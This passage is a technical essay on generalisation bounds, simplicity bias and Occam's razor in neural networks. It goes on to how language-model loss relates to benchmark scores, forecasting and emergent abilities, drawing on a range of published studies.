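Developers also use the same held-out set repeatedly to choose between models, which makes its results only slightly less reliable. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who picks the best of 100 million classifiers using 20,000 test items. With 99% probability, the winner's true error rate exceeds its measured one by less than 3.4 percentage points (their formula actually gives 2.4). The gap is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

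The guarantee applies only to data from the same source as the test items, and that source need not resemble the training data. For example, a low loss on a sample of OpenAI's private code is evidence that a model would do well on more of OpenAI's code, but the guarantee doesn't extend to contracts or poems.

### The Occam bound

The loss on the training data is a different matter, because training picks the model precisely for doing well on those items. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a good chance that somebody gets ten heads, and it would be a mistake to conclude that this person's coin is biased. The larger the pool one selects from, the more a good score may owe to luck. The Occam bound corrects for the size of the pool:

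1. Before seeing any data, fix a language for describing models in which no description is the beginning of another. Give a model with a K-bit description a weight of 2^−K. As with the codewords in the last section, these weights add up to at most 1.
2. Choose a small total probability of failure, δ, and allow each model the share δ × 2^−K.
3. For any one model fixed in advance, the probability that its true loss exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for t gives the model's margin.
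4. The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the margins hold for all the models at once, including whichever one training picks.

The result, for n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, is

test loss ≤ training loss + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A model that fits its training data well and has a short description, relative to the number of examples, must therefore do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. For a model that fits in one gigabyte, K is 8 billion bits. Ignoring the tiny contribution of δ, the margin is about 0.017 with 10 trillion examples. With a billion examples it is about 1.7, and researchers call such a bound vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

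K is the length of the description, not the number of parameters. A network with 100 billion parameters counts as a one-gigabyte model if someone can compress it to one gigabyte without making its predictions worse.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") reduce the number of bits further. Many neighbouring parameter settings often work equally well, so specifying the neighbourhood is enough. In place of K, these bounds use the number of bits needed to get from a starting distribution over models, fixed before seeing the data, to a distribution concentrated on good ones.

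### Networks that can memorise anything

For a long time, the standard theory instead measured the flexibility of a whole class of models, mainly by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The gap between training and test error is roughly proportional to √(VC dimension / n). The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite because they can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

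In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how badly this theory fits neural networks. They trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Networks of the same kind did well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels. If an architecture can match any labelling of its training set, its VC dimension is at least as large as that set, so the bound guarantees nothing about new pictures. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and they still thought so five years later.

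Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the description length of the trained network is such a measure, and that it had been available for decades. This length depends only on the solution that training found, not on the others the architecture could have represented. A network that has learned to recognise cats compresses well, but one that has memorised random labels does not, because random labels have no short description, as Blier and Ollivier's codes also showed. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues which guarantees, with 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

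Wilson also shows that polynomials can behave the same way as neural networks. Wilson fits a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. The usual advice for a small data set is to use a low degree, since a high-degree polynomial will wiggle to pass through every point. With the penalty, the fitted curve is nearly straight if the points lie on a line, and it bends as much as it needs to if they follow something more complicated. On three test problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every size of training set. It can also fit pure noise, as the networks did.

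Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent almost anything but favours some solutions over others. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about what language models mean for linguistics, similarly argues that soft constraints shape learning in large networks more than hard limits on what the networks can represent. It describes an experiment in which every "impossible" variant of English the researchers tried was harder to learn than English itself.

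### Bounds for language models

The Occam bound requires independent examples, but the tokens of a text depend on each other. One solution is to treat whole documents as the examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, and large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. To get K low enough, the researchers had to compress their models so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text.

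A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count individual tokens as data points, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Their method uses the difference, at each position, between the loss on the actual next token and the loss expected given the preceding text. Whatever the preceding text, this difference is zero on average. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums of independent items.

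With billions of tokens to divide by, the models need much less compression. Lotfi and colleagues took published models, rounded each parameter to a few bits, and computed these upper limits on the loss:

| Model | Text | Limit, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
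| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These limits are better than word statistics could achieve. The best limit for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the last few tokens, was 10.5 bits, using a single preceding token. Longer contexts made the limit worse because the table of counts became so large.

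Within each family in the table, the bound gets worse as the model gets larger, although the larger models predict better. A model with ten times the compressed size has a penalty about three times as large on the same text, and this increase outweighs its lower training loss. These bounds therefore can't be used to rank models.

The guarantee also covers only contexts that appear in the training text. It limits the average loss the model would have if every one of those contexts were kept and a new next token were drawn for each. This still tests generalisation, since most contexts allow many continuations.

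Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models trained at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They replace Azuma's inequality with one that gives a smaller margin when the model's loss varies little from token to token. The main term of their bound is then proportional to the number of bits of model per token of data, rather than to the square root of that number, as in the earlier bound.

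For a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, the margin has four parts, in nats per token:

- 1.2 for the description of the model;
- 0.5 for mixing in some guessing, which keeps the loss finite;
- 0.1 for the accuracy lost by rounding the parameters;
- 0.03 for the variation in loss between tokens.

The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the model's expected loss is at most 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing, so the model has learned patterns that hold beyond its training tokens. But 1.8 nats is about seven times the 0.25 nats that separated Chinchilla's loss from its fitted floor, so the bound is much too loose for assessing the small improvements that developers now pay for.

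The margin shrank as the open Pythia models grew, because the variation in loss and the increase in loss from rounding both fell. The main term stayed constant because the ratio of parameters to tokens did. Finzi and colleagues then estimated the information in each model from the area under its training curve, as in prequential coding. By this estimate, a model's information content grows only with about the square root of its size, so the information per training token falls with scale and the margin should keep shrinking. This method gave weaker bounds than counting parameters for the Pythia models, but the researchers expect it to give stronger ones starting somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

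They concede that this argument shows that the models are simple but doesn't explain why. The argument takes the shape of the training curve as given, and nobody has derived that shape from first principles for models of this size.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

One possible explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions from the start, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues. Goldblum and colleagues tested several versions of this idea.

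One experiment tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, which combined the number 2 and the position i in the sequence using addition, multiplication and integer division. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, roughly as in Solomonoff's ideal mixture. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest version did.

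GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also sampled from untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. These networks produced simple sequences, such as one token repeated ten times, far more often than expected by chance. The sequences were only ten tokens long and simplicity meant little more than repetition, so this bias is very different from a preference for simple explanations of the world.

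In a third, more telling experiment, Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small picture, then used the pictures to train networks designed for photographs. The pictures lacked the spatial structure that such networks exploit, but the networks still generalised well, and the Occam bound computed from their compressed size was close to their actual test error.

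Wilson discusses where the preference for simple solutions might come from. Simple solutions tend to be "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the predictions, so they take up more of the space of possible parameters. In work that Wilson cites, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network that fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the normal way. If that holds in general, the training algorithm doesn't need to favour simple solutions, because most solutions that fit the data are simple. The preference seems to be stronger in larger networks, for reasons that are only partly understood.

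### Does any of this justify Occam's razor?

Philosophers have objected that the mathematics supports a preference for simplicity less than it appears to. K depends on the language used to describe models, and for any model, however complicated, there is a language that describes it in one bit. The usual reply is that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but that constant may be larger than K itself.

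The bound survives this objection because it holds for any language chosen before seeing the data. But this also means that the guarantee doesn't come from simplicity. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who saw in 1978 that an arbitrary collection of rules would earn the same guarantee as an equally large collection of simple ones. Daniel Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that chooses from a small set of deliberately complicated rules, with the same guarantee. The guarantee comes from committing in advance to a short list of rules. Allowing only rules with short descriptions is one way to make such a list, since there are few short descriptions.

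The no-free-lunch theorems raise a more general difficulty. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to 19 of 20 yes-or-no questions. Of all the possible answer keys that agree with those 19, half have "yes" for the last one. Every method of guessing is therefore right half the time, averaged over all possible keys, including a method that always prefers the most complicated pattern. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Under another version, every learner fails on some task at which a different learner succeeds.

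Goldblum and colleagues answer that the average mostly covers data unlike real data. Nearly all possible sets of labels are patternless strings that no program can shorten, and the researchers prove that on such data a model's advantage over guessing, per example, is at most its description length divided by the number of examples. The researchers also used small networks to compress the labels of many real data sets to well below the length that random labels would need, which rules out, with enormous confidence, that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

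The theorems are therefore not a practical argument against general-purpose learners. This doesn't resolve David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies expecting past patterns to continue, because the compressibility of data so far is itself a past pattern.

In 1999 Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first recommends simple models because simplicity is desirable in itself, for example because simple models are easier to understand. The second recommends them because they are likely to be more accurate. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second, arguing that for every field where the simpler model predicts better, there could be another where it predicts worse. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, he wrote that the learning-theory bounds "give no guidance" on which set of models to start from.

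Sterkenburg agrees that Occam's razor has no absolute justification. He has also argued that Solomonoff's theory fails to provide one, and that Kolmogorov complexity is not an objective measure of simplicity. He offers a more modest defence of the razor, which is that anyone who wants a guarantee that training performance will carry over to unseen data must limit or penalise the flexibility of the models they consider.

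Sterkenburg's 2026 paper adds a reason to prefer simplicity even without believing that the world is simple. Imagine 100 nested classes of models, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. A learner can search the largest class without any preference, or it can penalise the larger classes. If the 25th class contains a good model, the penalty reduces the error bound to a little over half of what it would have been. If only the 100th class contains one, the penalty makes the bound about 2% worse. Preferring simplicity therefore risks a small loss for a large possible gain. Sterkenburg does not claim that the argument carries over to the less well understood techniques used in deep learning.

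The philosophical dispute has limited bearing on language models, because researchers don't have to assume in advance that text follows simple patterns. They can measure how well a model fits the data and how far the model can be compressed. If both results are good, the bound applies, whatever the reason for them. The dispute does matter for claims about data from other sources.

### From average loss to new problems

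Even within one source, a low average loss guarantees little about rare kinds of problem. Suppose a model's loss averages ε bits per token more than an ideal predictor's. The ideal predictor has the lowest expected loss in every context, so the model's excess can't be negative anywhere. If a kind of problem accounts for a fraction f of the tokens, the model's average excess on those tokens is at most ε/f, a limit that grows as f shrinks.

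The sums of three-digit numbers from the last section made up one token in 10,000. If the model is within 0.001 bits of the ideal, its excess on each answer could still be as much as 10 bits, almost what it would be if the model couldn't add at all. An excess below 0.1 bits is guaranteed only if ε is below 0.00001. Chinchilla's estimated distance from its floor, about 0.36 bits, was 36,000 times that. A real model may learn to add long before its loss is low enough to guarantee that it can. The calculation supports the idea behind Sutskever's detective story, that a low enough loss requires the ability, but only for problems that occur in the text, and at losses far below any that a large model has reached.

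If a kind of problem never occurs, f is zero and there is no limit. Suppose the sums in text from some source only involve numbers up to 999. A program that always adds correctly fits this text perfectly, and so does one that adds correctly up to 999 but answers "zero" for anything larger. Both programs get the same loss on any text from this source.

Occam's razor favours the first program, because the second needs an extra clause. Bengio and Whitammer state that in Bayesian statistics, when two theories explain the data equally well, one that is n bits shorter gets 2^n times the weight. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the odds favour real addition by about a million to one. People reason like this all the time, and this argument is probably the best reason to expect a good predictor to cope with new problems. But it assumes that the world follows the simpler rule outside the data and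 that the network's measure of simplicity agrees with ours, and the bounds establish neither.

The second condition can fail. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does a limited amount of computation for each token. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents it from running many short programs directly, and they cite work in which transformers learned shortcuts that fitted the training examples but generalised poorly. For a transformer, the easiest rule to represent may be one that a mathematician would consider needlessly complicated. Whether a given network has found the true rule has to be tested by experiment.

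A model solving a problem also has to continue text it wrote itself. If one step of a long proof is an odd mistake, the context for the next step may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has made the same complaint about learning theory in general, that people act on what they have learned and their actions change the conditions under which they learned it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers single tokens in existing text, and that a bound on the quality of what a model writes might be more relevant.

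The link between loss and performance on other tasks therefore rests on observation. For example, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the quantity that their token bounds limit for GPT-2 models of several sizes, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other tests. Larger models tend to do better on both, so a high correlation is unsurprising. None of these theorems implies that the correlation must continue, or that a model with a low average loss will reason correctly about kinds of problems absent from its training text.

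## Comparisons across many models: how closely loss and test scores move together

The simplest way to observe the link between loss and ability is to measure many finished models' loss on the same text and give them all the same tests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, did this with seven models of about 7 billion parameters. On program code from 2023, the models' order by compression matched their order on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, except that fifth and sixth places were swapped. The models' order by compression of scientific papers matched their order on the MMLU exam less closely. InternLM compressed the papers worst of the seven but came fourth in the exam.

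Such a comparison needs new text. Li and colleagues also tracked 500 Wikipedia articles month by month. Meta's LLaMA 65B, whose training data came mostly from before 2021, compressed the 2017 to 2022 versions to about 3.6% of their original size, but the 2023 versions to 4.7%. The much smaller LLaMA 7B went from 7.4% to 7.8%. Part of the large model's advantage on the older text therefore came from having memorized it.

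### Thirty-one public models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test across developers in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took 31 public base models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, from organisations including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. They defined a model's "intelligence" as its average score on twelve question-and-answer benchmarks. They justified this by citing Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but these benchmarks cover only a narrow range.

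To cover three areas, the researchers collected web pages, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers from the months just before the experiment. Each collection had about 100 million characters or more. Because more context lowers the loss, they gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for all the tests. They moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time, so nearly every token had plenty of text before it. They reported the loss in bits per character, which for English text is nearly the same as bits per byte.

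| Area | Benchmarks | Correlation with bits per character | Typical miss of a straight line, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the scores fall exactly on a straight line, rising as loss falls. These correlations are very strong for models with different tokenisers, designs and training data. In the knowledge area, the published scores imply that a drop of 0.01 bits per character goes with a gain of about 1.4 points.

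The mathematics figure leaves out Alibaba's three Qwen models, which showed signs of having been trained on test questions from two mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues checked models for this by looking at the least likely fifth of the tokens in each question. A model that gives even those tokens a high probability was probably trained on that question. The Qwen models also scored well above the line. Qwen 72B averaged 58.1, while Llemma 34B, with almost the same bits per character, averaged 42.3. With the Qwen models included, the correlation is about −0.89.

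Leaving those models out is reasonable if they had been trained for the test. The episode also supports using loss as a measure, since it is harder to train a model for fresh text. But a good explanation is not always available. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B scored 46.6 on coding and Code Llama 7B scored 32.7, although their losses were close, at 0.262 and 0.268 bits per character. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had used private training data resembling the tests, but they could not check this.

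The line also separates weak models from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones. In the knowledge comparison, the six largest models all scored between 61.0 and 63.2, and the correlation among them, calculated from the published figures, is only about −0.3. The sample is small, and any correlation weakens when the models are so alike. Still, a regulator or developer comparing the leading models would also be comparing a few similar models.

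The correlation also depended on the text used to measure loss. Mathematics scores correlated much more weakly with loss on web pages, and knowledge scores much more weakly with loss on code. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of Python and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than loss on either alone.

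### A line or a curve?

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with newer coding models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. They attributed this partly to the tests. Base models often format their answers in a way that the marking program cannot process. On one benchmark, the program could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2 3B's answers. The researchers briefly trained every model further on 4,995 examples chosen to teach the format without adding new knowledge, which reduced the number of such answers from StarCoder2 to one. They also widened the tests to cover more programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code.

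After these changes the correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was between loss and the logarithm of the score. Equal drops in loss therefore multiply the score by the same factor, so the gain in points grows as loss falls. Over a narrow range such a curve looks straight, which may be why Huang and colleagues saw a line. If the curve continued to hold, a straight line fitted to today's models would underestimate the gains from further reductions in loss, at least until scores approach 100%.

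### Predicting scores before training

Developers have a practical use for the relation, because they would like to know how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict this in two steps. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public collections of web text and other material. The first step was a scaling law that predicts loss from the compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. The second step was a formula for the average share of wrong answers, given the loss L:

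error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error falls. The share of correct answers therefore rises exponentially as the loss falls. Xuyang and colleagues found the same kind of curve for code.

They tested the method by predicting the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters from smaller models that together took a twentieth of the compute. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can predict how an everyday scene continues.

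| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

The average was easier to predict than the individual tasks because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. The figure of 0.05% was also partly luck. Without the largest of the smaller models, the same prediction was off by 10.6%, and a prediction for another model, trained on 900 billion tokens, was off by 3.6%. Gadre and colleagues had also chosen the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because a model of only 154 million parameters scored at least ten points above chance on them.

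### Why single tasks are hard to predict

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

The 39% figure is a reason for caution in forecasting a particular skill, but it does not mean that loss is irrelevant to the other 61% of tasks. The models were small by current standards, and a task that all of them fail will show no trend. The trend can also depend on the details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second group of models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose and fell in the first group but improved smoothly in the second, which was tested with a different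 number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first group, because the losses in the second covered too narrow a range. The researchers say that better measurement may remove some of the irregularity.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks, following each score through the steps of its calculation. The figures below are for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions:

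1. The model gives the right answer some probability among all possible continuations. The logarithm of this probability rises steadily with training compute. On about 90% of the questions, the correlation was above 0.75.
2. The marking program ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
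3. The program marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability. This weakened the correlations further.

The damage comes from the wrong options. As models improve, they tend to give more probability to all the listed answers, wrong ones included, since all of them are the sort of thing that might follow the question. An invented example with four options shows what can happen:

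| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right answer, in bits | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Mark | correct | wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer a much higher probability but still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that such effects may not cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option has a higher probability than the right one. To predict accuracy, one would have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question.

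This explains how an ability can improve steadily while its score does not, and it supports the use of loss, as researchers have largely concluded. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), researchers have recently avoided predicting accuracy on single tasks directly, and instead rely on loss, on averages over many tasks, or on the number of bits a model needs for the right answer. However, giving the right answer a higher probability doesn't help a user who needs that answer if the model still gives a wrong one.

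### The training data moves the line

Huang and colleagues compared models whose training data differed in unknown ways. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one ingredient at a time instead. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which avoids the trouble with wrong options. For any one set of training data, the two losses followed a curve of the form

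loss on answers = K × (loss on text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ come from the fit.

Changing the model's size, its context length or the settings of the training algorithm left the curve in place. A different tokeniser moved it slightly. So did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network of very different design. Different training data moved it a long way. These four models had about 420 million parameters each, and had trained on about 8 billion tokens:

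| Training data | Network | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Llama (transformer) | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The models trained on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had the same average loss on text, but the FineWeb-Edu model was far better at predicting the benchmark answers. Most of that difference came from MMLU, where its loss was 2.24 and the C4 model's was 5.33. The C4 model was slightly ahead on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The two models trained on The Pile were almost identical to each other on both measures. They predicted general text better than the FineWeb-Edu model did, but benchmark answers worse.

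Loss on textbooks would probably have been a better measure than loss on the five kinds of text, and would have picked out the FineWeb-Edu model. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for MMLU. But it requires choosing the text with a particular ability in mind, and different choices can give opposite answers. In one comparison by Lourie and colleagues, the task was to answer questions in a conversation. Models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on web text, but worse at the same loss on program code.

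Loss and test scores move together much more closely when the training data is held fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to judge new designs by their loss alone. There are still exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.609 at the usual setting and 2.706 at a setting ten times as strong, yet the model with the higher loss was noticeably better after fine-tuning on new tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay made no difference, but they tried only values up to the usual one and did no fine-tuning. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a base model can do immediately than to what it can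 do after further training.

### The same loss at a later date

Huang and colleagues compared models released within little more than a year of each other, too short a period to show whether the relation between loss and ability changes over time. On 30 November 2026, Ivanov published a test of whether it does, prompted by OpenAI's proposal and by the objection that post-training improves models without changing their loss.

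Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models (models with downloadable parameters that work through a problem at length before answering). They had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. For each one he took the loss of the base model underneath, corrected for the tokeniser, and the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number. He then fitted the equation

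index = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). The coefficient c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models had equally good base models, the one released a year later would be expected to score about 7 points higher.

Ivanov also estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models had been improving by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Roughly the other half of the frontier's progress went with falling loss. If the estimate carried over to the companies at the frontier, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

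The estimate was similar whether the losses came from web pages, code or miscellaneous text, all of it newer than the models' training data. Two differences may explain why the findings on training data above seem to conflict with this: those findings compared small models that had each learned from a single collection, and the index used here averages over many skills. Losses on the individual collections within each of the three mixtures did not always agree as well as losses on the whole mixtures did. Using only one company's models changed the estimate more, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

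The high R² comes from loss and date together, so it does not show how well loss alone would predict scores. The coefficient c measures the yearly change but not its cause. Better post-training is the obvious candidate, and longer reasoning before each answer is another. Developers may also have trained more directly for the benchmarks in the index, or changed their pretraining data in ways that help more with exams than with average text, as happened with FineWeb-Edu. All of these would raise c, and 19 models are too few to separate their effects. Ivanov doubts whether the trend would hold if a cap on loss pushed every developer to focus on post-training.

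### What changes along with the loss

The same difficulty affects every comparison of finished models. A model with lower loss usually has more parameters and more training data. It is often also newer, with more carefully filtered data and a developer that had more money to tune it. Each of these differences could improve test scores independently of average loss. The correlation between loss and test scores would look much the same if lower loss were only another effect of a bigger budget.

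Many of the models in Huang and colleagues' set are also related, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The set includes four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model, which share a design and most of their training data, and three sizes each of several other models. Within a family like this, the larger models are nearly always better at everything, so the family adds much less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they changed the ingredients separately. However, they used small models and measured the loss on benchmark answers instead of the share of questions answered correctly.

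Researchers can also only correlate loss with tests on which their models score differently. Gadre and colleagues kept the tasks that small models could partly do. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, because weaker ones score close to chance and add noise. They attributed the weaker correlation on HellaSwag to most models already getting over 80% of it right. When most models do well on a benchmark, the field replaces it with a harder one that the best models have begun to solve. All these averages leave out any ability that no current model has, so even a perfect correlation could not show how low the loss must go before that ability appears.

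## Emergent abilities: smooth loss, sudden skills

In the early 2020s, researchers kept finding tests on which small models did no better than guessing but a large one did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Loss had fallen smoothly across the same range of models. If abilities arrive this way, a falling loss curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

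The table shows some of the cases, with the smallest model that succeeded. LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gaining from writing out the steps of a maths problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
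| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected its design or training objective. They proposed trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test without any such change, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

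The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be part of the reason.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Many of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Wei and colleagues noted that this could make steady progress look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed this as a general explanation for emergent abilities and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

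Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is wholly right is then p^n. For ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, in bits | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | 35% |
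| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three wrong tokens and adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only one and a half but adds 49 points. The model improves throughout, but most of the improvement comes before most of the rise in the score.

The jump looks sharper when tests are small and researchers have few model sizes to compare. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

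Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens needed correcting in the same answers. With more test questions, even the small models got more exact answers than chance would give.

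They then went through the published BIG-Bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and the usual all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. That percentage means less if most of the tests used those two metrics anyway. As a more direct check, they rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, using the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

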